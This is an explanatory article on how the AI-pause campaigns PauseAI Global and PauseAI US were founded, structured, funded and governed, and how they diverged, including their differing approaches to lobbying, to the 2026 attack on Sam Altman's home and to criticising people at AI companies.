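# PauseAI US and PauseAI Global: how two organisations with one name came to separate

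## Founding and legal separation, 2023 to 2024

PauseAI Global and PauseAI US are nonprofits that campaign for an international treaty to halt work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, until someone can show that they are safe. PauseAI Global is a Dutch foundation that coordinates national groups in many countries. PauseAI US is a separate American body led by its founder, Holly Elmore. In late August 2026, after the two had shared a name for more than two years, PauseAI Global publicly withdrew its support from PauseAI US's leadership. Readers of the forum LessWrong debated the decision at length under the post *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*.

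### The open letter and the two founders

Both campaigns began in the spring of 2023. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to one quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but the laboratories did not pause.

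Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. He ran the Dutch software firm Ontola, but put his job on hold that spring because he worried about existential risk, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, the group's first public action was a protest outside the Brussels lobbying office of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer.

Elmore took a doctorate in evolutionary biology at Harvard, where she also spent years organising for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. She then studied the welfare of wild animals at the think tank Rethink Priorities. She had heard arguments about AI risk in those circles for about ten years without working on it. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, from early 2024, she attributed the change to the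 open letter and a run of opinion polls that showed wide public support for regulating AI. People in AI safety had long assumed that the public would not grasp the danger and that politicians would dismiss anyone who raised it. Elmore took the polls as evidence that this no longer held and expected her colleagues to start campaigning. They were less keen than she had hoped, so she started campaigning herself. In the Future of Life Institute's profile, *Holly Elmore*, she also dates her decision to the letter, after which she saw a role for herself "that wasn't being tried".

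Elmore asked for much more than the letter did. She told The Inside View that by a pause she meant an indefinite, global halt to training runs that use significantly more resources than those behind existing models. The halt would end when researchers had solved the safety problem.

Her first protest, outside Meta's building in San Francisco, drew 25 people who objected to Meta releasing its language models openly. Her second, in a San Francisco park, was one of seven held around the world ahead of the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. By then she was working with Meindertsma. She, Meindertsma (under the username joepio) and Joseph Miller, who later led PauseAI UK, signed an article titled *The International PauseAI Protest: Activism under uncertainty*. It appeared in about the autumn of 2023, according to the listing on EA Forum's *PauseAI* topic page, before any of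 the PauseAI organisations existed legally.

### Three registrations in seven weeks

The plan for PauseAI's legal entities is set out in an unsigned Discord thread, *Legal entitiy / entities for PauseAI*, which appears to date from mid-November 2023. The writer, almost certainly Meindertsma, wanted a legal entity to receive funds and give the campaign a lasting structure. He thought the campaign would probably need several, because hiring people in different countries is simpler with an employer in each, and he wanted a central body to coordinate them. He proposed basing that body in the Netherlands, partly because he lived there and partly because other campaigning organisations, such as Greenpeace, had their legal headquarters there. He favoured a stichting, a Dutch foundation with a board and no members, over a vereniging, an association with members.

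An early version of PauseAI's *Legal information* page says PauseAI UK Ltd was incorporated on 28 December 2023, with William Baird as its director. PauseAI US followed on 24 January 2024 as a California nonprofit public benefit corporation, with Elmore as its contact. A later version of the page, PauseAI's *Legal Information*, says the Dutch foundation, Stichting PauseAI, was founded on 13 February 2024.

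Elmore's organisation, PauseAI US, registered in California twenty days before the Dutch foundation was established, so it cannot have begun as a legal subsidiary of the foundation.

The order of registration could also mislead in the other direction. Meindertsma's campaign was eight months old by January 2024, Elmore took its name, and the planning thread had proposed national bodies around a Dutch centre before any existed. A later update to the thread read, "We now have an NL, US, and UK entity!" The "we" includes Elmore's organisation. In a fundraising post of late 2024, Elmore similarly called PauseAI the overarching name of the movement, and described PauseAI US as both "a separate legal entity from the other PauseAIs" and the movement's official organisation in the United States. It is probably fairest to describe them as sister organisations under a common plan, one of which had the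 older claim to the name.

It is much less clear how the two organisations were to settle a disagreement. On its organisation page, PauseAI describes one international entity and several national ones. The national groups are responsible for strategy in their own countries, and their leaders meet regularly to coordinate. The page describes no power for the international body to overrule a national one, and neither it nor the two legal pages mention any agreement about who could use the name.

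### Why a separate American body

Elmore's own explanation is mostly about money. She said in late 2024 that she had been able to leave her previous job because individual donors gave her between about $400 and $10,000 each. The donors were members of Giving What We Can, a community of people who pledge part of their income to charity, and did not need a tax deduction. She also had a grant from the Lightspeed programme, made out to her as an individual. This was enough to support one organiser, but to approach foundations she needed charitable status, her own or somebody else's, so she "quickly got to work" on an American charity. She had told The Inside View that PauseAI US was to be the organisation for this kind of work in the United States.

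These are good reasons for having an American organisation, but they don't explain why it had no formal tie to the Dutch one. The documents from 2023 and 2024 contain little on that point. Elmore mentions no disagreement with Meindertsma over strategy or tone in the fundraising post, and the only reason given in the planning thread is the convenience of hiring locally. Perhaps nobody gave the matter much thought. Tax relief and employment law are national, so an international campaign that wants American donors and staff will usually set up an American charity, whether or not its founders agree about everything else.

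### What each legal form allows

The choice of form mattered later because it settled who could dismiss whom.

A stichting, or Dutch foundation, has no members or owners who could vote out its directors. Under Dutch law, a foundation's articles determine how directors are appointed and dismissed, and in many foundations the board fills its own vacancies. A court can also remove a director for serious failings at the request of a public prosecutor or an interested party. Stichting PauseAI had three unpaid board members: Meindertsma as chairman, Michiel van den Ingh as treasurer and Otto Barten as secretary. The foundation's policy plan allowed it to hire staff but not its own board members.

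A California public benefit corporation can have voting members who elect the directors, but most have none, and their directors choose their own successors under the bylaws. No more than 49 per cent of directors may be people the corporation pays or their close relatives. The board appoints the officers and can dismiss them, subject to any employment contract, so the board of PauseAI US had the power to remove Elmore as executive director, and donors and Meindertsma's board did not. California also allows the bylaws to give an outside body the right to name directors, but PauseAI Global probably had no such right, since it resorted to a public disendorsement in 2026.

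Under UK law, the British company's members can remove a director by a simple majority vote, and its donors get tax relief only if the authorities recognise it as a charity.

Whether donors could deduct their gifts depended on the country where they paid tax. Dutch taxpayers can deduct gifts to a foundation with ANBI status, the Dutch recognition for organisations that serve the public benefit. PauseAI at first listed its application as pending, but a later PauseAI page dates the status from 13 February 2024, the day the foundation was established, so the tax authority seems to have backdated it. American donors ordinarily could not deduct gifts to the same foundation, because US law limits the deduction to gifts to charities organised in the United States.

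When Elmore was raising money in late 2024, PauseAI US did not yet have its own 501(c)(3) status, the tax category for American charities. Donors could still deduct their gifts because an existing charity, Manifund, acted as fiscal sponsor, taking in the money under Manifund's 501(c)(3) status and keeping 5 per cent.

### The lobbying limit, worked through

Charitable status also restricts how an American campaign can spend its money. A 501(c)(3) may not support or oppose candidates for office. By default, it may lobby only if lobbying is no "substantial part" of its activities, a phrase Congress never defined. A charity can replace this vague rule with a fixed limit on lobbying spending by making the 501(h) election, and Elmore wrote that she was setting up PauseAI US on that basis.

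Under the election a charity may spend on lobbying up to 20 per cent of the first $500,000 that it spends on its charitable purposes in a year, with lower percentages above that. At most a quarter of the allowance may go on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators about particular legislation. Lucido Data's *PAUSEAI US*, a summary of the organisation's annual tax return, gives revenue of about $288,000 and expenses of about $249,000 for 2024. If all of those expenses counted as charitable spending, and if the election covered the whole year, the limits were:

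- all lobbying: 20% × $249,000 = $49,800
- grassroots lobbying, within that total: 25% × $49,800 = $12,450

If the staff had spent $30,000 of paid time asking congressional offices to back a bill, $19,800 would have been left, of which at most $12,450 could have gone on asking the public to do the same. A charity that overspends pays a 25 per cent tax on the excess, and one that overspends heavily over a four-year period can lose its exemption.

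The election suits a group that relies on volunteers, because only spending counts towards the limit. Volunteers can telephone their senators without using up any of it, though the wages of an employee who trains them to do so can count. In 2024 Felix De Simone, the organising director of PauseAI US, ran letter-writing workshops for the public, some of them aimed at the California legislature while it considered SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models. His pay for the time he spent on those would ordinarily have counted towards the $12,450.

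Much of the organisation's other work did not count towards the lobbying limit. A protest asking OpenAI to change a policy is not lobbying, since a company is not a legislature. A general campaign for a pause treaty is mostly not lobbying either, because Treasury regulations treat a treaty as legislation only once the president's representative begins to negotiate it, and no government was negotiating a pause. Asking Congress to pass a specific resolution in favour of a pause would count as lobbying.

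Elmore was also setting up a second organisation, the PauseAI US Action Fund, under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, which allows unlimited lobbying for the organisation's purposes but gives donors no tax deduction. She expected that PauseAI US would not need it for a while. PauseAI Global, as a Dutch foundation, faced no comparable percentage limit on lobbying.

### Working together in 2024

In February 2024, the month Stichting PauseAI was established, Elmore led a protest outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. She had planned it about six weeks ahead as a general protest against the company. News then broke that OpenAI had revised its usage policy, the rules on what customers may do with its models, and had taken on work for the Pentagon. The organisers made reversing that policy change their "small ask", the topical demand meant for journalists, alongside their permanent "big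 ask" of a pause.

In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, Elmore explained that she had mistakenly written "charter" instead of "usage policy" in the press release, and had then repeated the mistake aloud. OpenAI's charter states its founding principles, so the error made a change to customer rules sound like something far more serious, a breach of those principles. By her account, she spent hours finding and correcting copies, added correction notes, and told the protesters in their group chat. Mikhail Samin, who attended the protest, thought this was not enough. He published a post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, and in its title accused "an EA" of deceptive messaging and called for mechanisms to prevent such plans. Elmore said the error was honest and the accusation was hurtful. She replied that PauseAI US was not an effective altruist organisation and would not submit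 to that community's oversight.

That exchange did not set the two PauseAI organisations against each other. PauseAI lists the OpenAI protest among its own milestones, without indicating that the founder of a separate organisation had run it. The next milestone is a set of coordinated protests in May 2024, before the AI summit in Seoul, in thirteen countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway.

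People later disagreed about how close the two organisations were in this period. In 2026 Dave Kasten complained that PauseAI Global was failing to describe accurately "how closely the orgs were linked at the beginning (despite their formal independence)". He was commenting on *Existential AI Safety Needs an Effective Social Movement* (2026), a fundraising post by two PauseAI Global staff members, da Rui and Fournes. Kasten is a party to the quarrel and says that Elmore has repeatedly attacked him in public. He gave no details of the early link, but an old PauseAI staffing list supports his claim. It shows De Simone as leader of the international communications team, which produced PauseAI Global's website, newsletters, press releases and social media posts. By the autumn of 2024 De Simone was on the staff of PauseAI US.

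## Two organisations under one name, 2025 to mid-2026

In October 2024, De Simone was working for PauseAI US while also leading PauseAI Global's Organisers team, where local organisers shared their experiences. PauseAI Global was still largely a volunteer network, and people moved easily between the two organisations. Over the next eighteen months, PauseAI Global hired paid leaders and wrote rules for its chapters. PauseAI US stayed very small and focused mostly on Congress.

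### PauseAI Global gets a paid leadership

Until late 2025, a leadership team of around twenty people steered PauseAI Global, with a different subset attending each meeting. Much of the decision-making happened on a Discord chat server that da Rui and Fournes call "sprawling".

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 open letter, funded the change. PauseAI Global announced the grant in its newsletter in September 2025 and advertised four paid posts: a policy director, a community manager, and leads for the British and French chapters. At the time, it had just over 600 members and chapters in 13 countries.

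Maxime Fournes became chief executive that December. He had been a machine learning engineer. According to PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*, he joined in November 2023 and worked full time and unpaid for two years, mostly on building the French chapter. Meindertsma stayed on as chairman of the board. Under the structure that PauseAI Global published by March 2026, Fournes and two other paid directors, Irina Tavera for organising and Jonathan Moody for communications, set strategy and allocate money. The board approves the strategy, the annual budget and major structural changes, but stays out of daily operations. Experienced volunteers can sit on an advisory council by invitation. They may argue strongly against a proposal until the executives decide, but are then expected to go along with the decision.

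All this was done with little money. Da Rui and Fournes put total spending since 2023 at under $600,000. Longterm Wiki's online database entry *PauseAI — annual-revenue* gives a higher figure for donations, €715,000 up to December 2025. The difference may be money the foundation had not yet spent. Some of the budget went to national groups, including the British chapter, which PauseAI Global paid for until the end of June 2026, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. PauseAI Global also gave volunteers small grants for flyers and events. Da Rui and Fournes estimated that it needed $300,000 a year just to keep the executive team and hold two conferences.

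### The charter and the brand licence

The new leadership also turned the network into a federation. The Federation Charter, which PauseAI Global issued on 26 March 2026, sorts the network's groups into three tiers by maturity and accountability. A local group is an informal gathering in a city or country. It needs approval from the national chapter's lead or from Tavera before using PauseAI resources or appearing on the website. A chapter has shown that it can run long campaigns and hold a core team together, and it gets more support in return for more responsibility. PauseAI Global pays the directors of chapters it considers strategically important. Other chapter leads are volunteers or are employed by their own chapter.

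Every chapter adopts the same core values, mission statement, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct. It can add to these documents but not contradict them. It uses the PauseAI name under a licence that PauseAI Global can revoke, for example if the chapter began campaigning against all AI. PauseAI Global also intended to take control of the chapters' web domains and social media accounts so that it could withdraw those too, but it had not finished doing so by June 2026.

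Da Rui and Fournes say these powers are meant to guard against drift and capture in a movement they want to grow quickly. The worry has some basis. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated in a comment on their post that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other AI risks or grievances.

There is no public record of PauseAI US signing the charter or a brand licence, and it probably signed neither. It had been using the name for two years before the charter existed. In June 2026, less than three months after the charter was published, da Rui and Fournes described it as "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach". A licence would also have given PauseAI Global a simpler remedy than a public disendorsement. If PauseAI US signed neither document, the main safeguard against drift did not cover one of the best-known organisations using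 the name.

### Changing what politicians can afford to do

PauseAI Global's theory of how it might bring about a treaty starts with a politician who already agrees. Da Rui and Fournes imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI risk, more or less believes it, and does nothing. To act, she would have to use political capital and oppose an industry that her own government is courting, and no voter has ever raised the subject with her. If her constituents had been writing to her about it for six months, she could act on the same briefing and defend her decision to colleagues. Da Rui and Fournes say they met such a politician in Brussels in February 2026, when the MEP Saskia Bricmont told them that she agreed but needed more public support.

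So the first step is to organise voters who are worried but silent. Their letters need not be eloquent. Da Rui and Fournes follow the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that politicians respond to a movement's worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. They leave the detailed arguments to experts who give briefings. The next step is to repeat this in enough countries. As some governments adopt controls, it becomes harder for others to hold out, and a state with enough influence can convene talks.

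They list five conditions for a treaty:

- a public mandate that makes signing politically rewarding
- agreement among elites that a pause is the responsible course
- political will in several major powers
- a technical and legal framework that is ready to use
- an organisation able to turn a sudden event into political action

PauseAI Global hopes to supply the first, third and fifth, and leaves the other two mostly to experts and policy organisations. The fifth is the reason for its hurry, because Da Rui and Fournes expect some event to open a brief window for action and think only a movement that already exists could use it.

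A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, doubted that politicians need this kind of pressure. In the "Fable ban" of June 2026, the American government had moved against Anthropic's most advanced AI without any visible public campaign for it to do so. Fournes conceded that governments sometimes act without a constituency, but argued that another executive can undo such a decision overnight, whereas a treaty has to last through changes of government. This seems right about treaties, though it also means that the voters would have to stay organised for years.

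### What the campaigns of early 2026 produced

The largest event was a march in London in February 2026. About 300 people walked from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta. Da Rui and Fournes call it the largest AI safety protest up to then. A handful had come to PauseAI's first protest in 2023. PauseAI organised the march with groups that care mainly about present-day harms from AI. Da Rui and Fournes write that people who came because of those harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at an assembly afterwards.

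A marcher who attended the assembly disputed this. They said that people sat at tables of about eight and listed their concerns, that nobody visibly changed their mind, and that the organisers had settled on the pause demand before the march began. They also complained that PauseAI's speaker had not mentioned existential risk. Transformer's news report on the march, *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*, says PauseAI's leaders did speak about it, so the two accounts may concern different speeches. The march was good evidence that PauseAI could bring people out alongside other groups, but much weaker evidence that it had persuaded them.

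In Brussels the same month, PauseAI Global trained about eighty people from fifteen countries and held a conference at the European Parliament, with Stuart Russell as the main speaker. Eight MEPs attended. Afterwards Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the EU's AI Act through Parliament, suggested extending the code of practice for general-purpose AI towards conditional limits on developing AI beyond certain capability thresholds.

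PauseAI Global's first coordinated campaign also took place in February, around the AI summit in India. Twelve chapters took part, and their supporters sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. They used Activoice, an online tool for sending a personalised email in under a minute. The tool gave PauseAI Global its first real participation figures. But emails that take so little effort may carry less weight, since da Rui and Fournes themselves argue that representatives look for evidence of effort.

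Some chapters did much more than send emails. The German chapter briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag and collected 152 professors' signatures on a statement calling for red lines on AI. The French chapter had over a hundred paying members and its own payroll, and had started ten local groups since December.

Most of these numbers measure activity rather than changes in policy. Benifei's suggestion came closest to such a change. Da Rui and Fournes also acknowledge that chapters had planned most of the early 2026 events before the new leadership arrived, so the results are weak evidence of whether the reorganisation worked.

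One prospective donor thought PauseAI Global's strategy was close to the best available, but had held off donating because companies build frontier AI mainly in the United States and, to a lesser extent, China, and PauseAI Global operated in neither. The donor guessed, without claiming evidence for the number, that a treaty was three times as likely to succeed if it started with American policymakers rather than Australian ones. Australian volunteers replied that smaller countries can propose terms that neither superpower would see as surrender. They may be right, but any such treaty would still need an American signature, and PauseAI US was the organisation asking American voters to demand one.

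### PauseAI US and its work in Congress

PauseAI US had three employees in mid-2026: Elmore, De Simone, and Alvaro Cuba, a fundraiser. It had raised about $100,000 for the first half of 2025 through Manifund, its fiscal sponsor, including a single gift of $90,000. In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a $200,000 grant to PauseAI US, about 70 per cent of the organisation's 2024 revenue. The institute was by then PauseAI Global's largest funder.

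Elmore had found it harder to raise money from effective altruists. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she recalled spending "tons of time" on demanding questions during a donation election, a vote on which projects should share a pot of money. She ranked well but received none of the pot, though some readers of the discussion donated separately.

With so few staff, PauseAI US depended on volunteers to lead its local groups. In April 2025 it advertised for leaders who could give five to ten hours a week. By the spring of 2026 it had founded more than 50 groups in 25 states. By its own count, it had also held 194 meetings with lawmakers and prompted over 5,000 calls and emails. The figure for calls is rough because volunteers reported them through an online form, and PauseAI US suspected that many went unrecorded. It was trying to raise $10,000 for software that would log calls automatically.

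De Simone had begun much of this lobbying himself. He called it "low-hanging fruit", because many congressional offices had never heard of the risk that people could lose control of AI. By mid-2026 the priority had shifted to volunteers meeting their own representatives' offices in their home districts. In April volunteers also came to Washington for two days of meetings and a demonstration outside the Capitol. They asked for a treaty and public statements about extinction risk. They also offered a milder option, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal.

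It is hard to find a result in Congress that PauseAI US clearly caused. The group says 500 of its supporters' calls were aimed at stopping federal attempts to override state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate removed a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, but the vote was 99 to 1, so a few hundred calls are unlikely to have decided it.

### A big demand and smaller ones

PauseAI US expects most of its effect to come from moving the Overton window, the range of policies politicians think they can support without looking extreme, so it expects to be useful even if it never wins a treaty. If voters keep asking a senator to halt frontier AI, a bill that merely requires companies to test their models starts to look like a compromise. PauseAI US also argues that a pause is easier to explain than technical safety research, because people understand waiting until somebody knows how to build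 a thing safely, and they know what to ask their representative for.

This works only if officials take the big demand seriously. If a congressional office dismisses a pause as a fringe idea, it may think less of the testing bill the same visitors recommend. PauseAI US has offered no measurement of which effect is larger, and the count of 194 meetings does not show which is.

PauseAI Global also expects to help milder policies along, but for a different reason. Da Rui and Fournes think organised voters would strengthen any serious safety measure, and they call the pause an instrument that they would exchange for a better one. They expect power to come from the voters, whereas PauseAI US relies more on the demand itself. In practice the difference was small, because both organisations trained volunteers, sent them to legislators, held protests and asked for the same treaty. They differed far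 more over how to treat people who work at AI companies.

### Meetings, listings and three PauseCons

The regular meetings of national leaders continued into late 2025, according to PauseAI Global. The restructuring made them monthly for chapter heads and added regular check-ins with Tavera. It is unclear whether Elmore attended them.

In public the two looked like one network. In February 2026 PauseAI Global listed Elmore on its website among the heads of its national chapters, and named PauseAI US as an example of the national organisations that ran their own campaigns "while we coordinate globally". Its newsletter celebrated the Senate's 99–1 vote and gave credit to "PauseAI volunteers and others". Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, from late 2025, also presents the American and British organisations as the most prominent local groups of a network that Meindertsma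 led.

The two organisations also used the name PauseCon for separate conferences. PauseAI UK ran the first on behalf of PauseAI Global in London in June 2025. PauseAI Global held the second, the training event for eighty people, in Brussels in February 2026. The Washington gathering in April was also a PauseCon, but PauseAI US organised it alone. Its invitation, *PauseCon US*, offers workshops on lobbying Congress and does not mention PauseAI Global.

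### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, the day before the Washington PauseCon, somebody attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with an incendiary weapon. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that police arrested a 20-year-old man and prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. Online commentators soon called him a "PauseAI activist".

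He had joined PauseAI Global's public Discord server about two years earlier. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he posted 34 messages there, none of which explicitly called for violence. Moderators had found one message ambiguous and warned him about it. He had no role in the organisation and attended none of its events. PauseAI Global condemned the attack and banned him. It also disclosed that a moderator had begun deleting his messages, which was usual after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them. It argued that peaceful movements make violence less likely, because frightened people who act alone have nobody to urge restraint. The statement does not mention PauseAI US.

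Elmore was flying to Washington when the news broke, and she was asked about the suspect when she landed. She told the Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman, in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), that her group had no reason to think he "had much to do with us". She pointed out that the server was global and separate from the channels PauseAI US used to organise, and that PauseAI's rules had always forbidden violence. She felt that people had smeared her organisation in the same week its volunteers were lawfully lobbying Congress.

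The article also shows that the legal separation meant little to outsiders. Goldman correctly called PauseAI US a separate organisation, but the photograph at the top was of Elmore, and Goldman later referred to her as "Pause AI's Elmore". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI safety campaigners, told Goldman that apocalyptic language can radicalise anxious young people, and cited a 2024 film in which Elmore urges activists to grasp how little time is left. Weiss-Blatt added that Elmore had never advocated violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against grouping violent groups with those that ask for regulation or a pause.

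Elmore had taken a hard line on lawbreaking, and PauseAI US had been at least as strict about it as PauseAI Global. Two former PauseAI participants, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had wanted civil disobedience, and she told Goldman that she "kicked them out". They founded a separate group, Stop AI, in 2024. When Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in September 2025, PauseAI Global told its newsletter readers that it was not behind the strike but had "a huge amount of respect" for people willing to do uncomfortable things to warn the public.

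Two months after the attack, da Rui and Fournes listed association with violence among the main dangers to their movement, and called it potentially catastrophic unless they acted fast. In the same post they said that PauseAI US was a distinct organisation. One commenter wrote that credit and blame would keep passing between the two organisations, whatever disclaimers they issued, unless one changed its name.

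## How each treats AI companies and the people who work there

When arguing for a pause, Elmore publicly criticised individuals at AI companies by name, including some who had joined to make AI safer. PauseAI Global criticised what companies did and tried not to judge anyone's character. They disagreed most about Anthropic, because it talks more about the danger of AI than its rivals do and employs many people from the AI safety community.

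### Elmore's case against joining or defending the companies

Elmore holds that building frontier AI is wrong because it puts everyone at risk, and that it is also wrong to work for the companies building it or make excuses for them. She makes no exception for safety researchers. In her view, they help a company reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, when the company should stop. She also doubts that their research can succeed without outside regulation, since the researchers either work for the companies or depend on them for access to the models.

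Elmore explained this at length around the start of July 2026 to Liron Shapira, who hosts the debate show Doom Debates and is a member of PauseAI US. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Shapira went through her public quarrels with her and objected to several. Elmore said her "call-out phase" began when the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, for Anthropic. She called him a sellout. She was angry that he had published a long essay setting out the reasons not to go, had gone anyway, and had been congratulated for it. Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that, despite serious concerns, he was going because he thought he could do useful work on the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI.

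Some of the people Elmore criticises do not work for AI companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on new models, puts the chance of catastrophe at about 70 per cent. Elmore said his enthusiasm for Claude taught readers that they could believe in the danger and carry on as usual. She compared him to a bank regulator whose friends all work at the bank. According to Shapira, Mowshowitz replied that the amount of criticism was out of proportion to his role. Shapira then pointed out that he himself also praises Claude and owns shares in AI companies. Elmore said that investing in them was "playing with fire", but conceded that she might be going easy on Shapira because they had known each other for years.

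Elmore defends her bluntness as the only approach likely to work. If she politely asks someone whether they have considered the risks of joining Anthropic, she expects to hear that they have thought about AI safety for ten years. She thinks an insult may at least make them examine their motives. In the subtitle of *On callouts*, an essay she published on 27 June 2026, she writes that hesitating to correct such people would "sell out the entire world for their comfort". She refuses to give them the benefit of the doubt, which she thinks the industry depends on, and speculates openly about what they privately want. She admits that she often writes in anger and has not calculated all her posts for their effect. Elmore has said that her posts represent the worldview of PauseAI US, much as a founder embodies a start-up.

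### Her break with effective altruism

Elmore directed much of her anger at effective altruism, the community she came from. In June 2025 she wrote in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* that the community had "a serious courage problem" because its members were afraid of losing their standing with AI companies. Elsewhere she called its AI safety work "a talent program for Anthropic" because the people it trains so often take jobs at frontier companies.

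Elmore also says that Open Philanthropy gave her nonsensical reasons in 2023 for not exploring a pause, in order to protect Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at Anthropic. Elmore's account of why the funder turned her down is still an inference.

In her farewell post to the EA Forum, *"Influence from within" on AI doesn't work, so bye bye*, Elmore said she would not be friends with anyone who worked for an AI lab, or go to parties where she had to be nice to them, though she offered to help anyone who wanted to leave. One reader, who had given PauseAI $30,000 partly because of her earlier posts, replied that writing off people like him was a mistake. Another cited a survey of forum users in which 39 per cent wanted advanced AI paused immediately or never built, and only 5 per cent wanted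 to speed it up. A third answered that Elmore was criticising people who believed in the danger and stayed friendly with the companies anyway. The survey covered views on policy, so it could not show how many forum users fit that description.

### PauseAI Global's rule and the DeepMind protest

PauseAI Global set out the opposite approach in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, published after the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home. It wrote that it avoids personal attacks because it considers them unethical, whether or not they would help its cause. It also hoped to bring citizens, politicians and the industry into the same discussion. Fournes and many of the staff and volunteers had left technical jobs in the industry over the dangers of AI, so they had reason to think others might do the same.

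da Rui and Fournes distinguish between company leaders who feel trapped and those who are reckless. The first group stays in the race because it thinks the outcome would be worse if it dropped out, and PauseAI Global wants to show it a way out through a treaty. The second is "prepared to gamble everyone's lives" in order to win, and a treaty would have to bind it. Calling people reckless comes close to judging their character. Protesters have also chanted at a PauseAI event that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, were reckless. PauseAI Global's rule seems in practice to permit harsh words about how people use their power, but not verdicts on their private motives or their worth.

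Its 2025 campaign against Google DeepMind is an example of this rule. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google and other companies had promised to be open about how they tested their most capable models for danger. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, but did not publish a safety report until weeks later. PauseAI responded in June with its biggest protest up to then, holding a mock trial of the company with a judge and jury outside DeepMind's London office. It also publicised a letter in which British parliamentarians called on Hassabis to honour the commitments. Time's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025) includes the company's reply that it was fulfilling them.

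Anyone could check this accusation by comparing the promise with the dates of the release and the report. A member of parliament could sign the letter without believing that AI might cause human extinction, or that Hassabis was a bad man. But Google could also meet the letter's demands by publishing its next report on time, and still continue building frontier AI. A company can't answer Elmore's accusation so easily, because she objects to building frontier AI in the first place.

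### Two uses of Anthropic's own words

Elmore calls Anthropic the "final boss", after the hardest opponent in a video game. One of her main complaints concerns its responsible scaling policy, a set of promises about which safeguards it would have in place before its models became more dangerous. She says the company abandoned these promises twice and explained each time that it now knew better. She also objects to Anthropic writing the values of an AI that it expects to become very powerful, because she thinks the public should decide those values.

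Elmore was delighted by the "Fable ban" of June 2026. She argued that if Anthropic thought its technology was so dangerous, it should not have released it. Shapira replied that the model, Fable, was probably doing more good than harm, and that the real danger was the superintelligence still to come. Elmore answered that people needed to practise turning back before they reached the edge of the cliff.

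PauseAI Global has treated Anthropic's warnings as support. Its article on respectful dialogue quoted Anthropic calling it "alarming" that the world was heading for superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry. The organisation also listed Amodei among the people who shared its concern. Such warnings may well persuade politicians, because a company with a great deal of money at stake has little reason to exaggerate its own product's potential to cause a catastrophe. Sceptics answer that the warnings also advertise the product's power.

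Elmore uses the same kind of statement, a company's warning about AI, as evidence of guilt. In *Holly's basilisk*, her 2026 essay about who will answer for AI development, she wrote that the companies had been "writing their own prosecution" by describing the danger and going ahead. She suspects that some of Anthropic's remarks about a possible pause are meant to reassure its employees. The two readings can both be true, since an honest warning can show both that a danger exists and that the speaker knew about it. In practice they conflict, because executives who expect their warnings to appear in an indictment will probably issue fewer of them.

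The two organisations also differ over Anthropic's main justification for its work. The company says it must build frontier AI because China or a less careful competitor would otherwise get there first. Elmore calls this the "Anthropic Defense" and objects that Anthropic invents the alternative it judges itself against, so it only has to be slightly better than its worst rival. Da Rui and Fournes concede more. They agree that one company pausing alone is no long-term answer, which is partly why they want a treaty. Even so, a company that sincerely believed this argument would presumably push governments hard to stop everyone at once. Shapira thinks Anthropic has not done so, and suggested that people with job offers from the company should demand the right to say publicly that somebody ought to stop it.

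### From danger to blame

Shapira does not accept all of Elmore's accusations, but he has defended her general practice with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. If anyone builds superintelligence soon, it will probably kill everyone.
2. Employees of frontier AI companies are helping to build it.
3. Helping to bring about such a catastrophe is gravely wrong.
4. So these employees are behaving badly enough that others may judge them morally.

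Many people reject the first premise, and even some who accept it dispute the argument. One reader replied that a harmful act makes someone a bad person only if they know it is harmful. A researcher who sincerely believes that her work at Anthropic lowers the risk would reject the second premise as it applies to her. She may be wrong, and her work may do harm, but she is not knowingly endangering anyone.

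The same reader saw that this excuse has limits. People deceive themselves, especially when they have a large salary or company shares to protect, and they can be at fault for not looking hard enough at what their employer is doing. The heads of several companies have also spoken publicly about the risk of extinction, so they cannot plead ignorance. The argument is therefore strongest against senior people who have acknowledged the danger and weakened their own safeguards, and much weaker against an employee whose reasoning nobody outside has examined. It can show that her job is wrong, but not that she took it out of vanity or greed.

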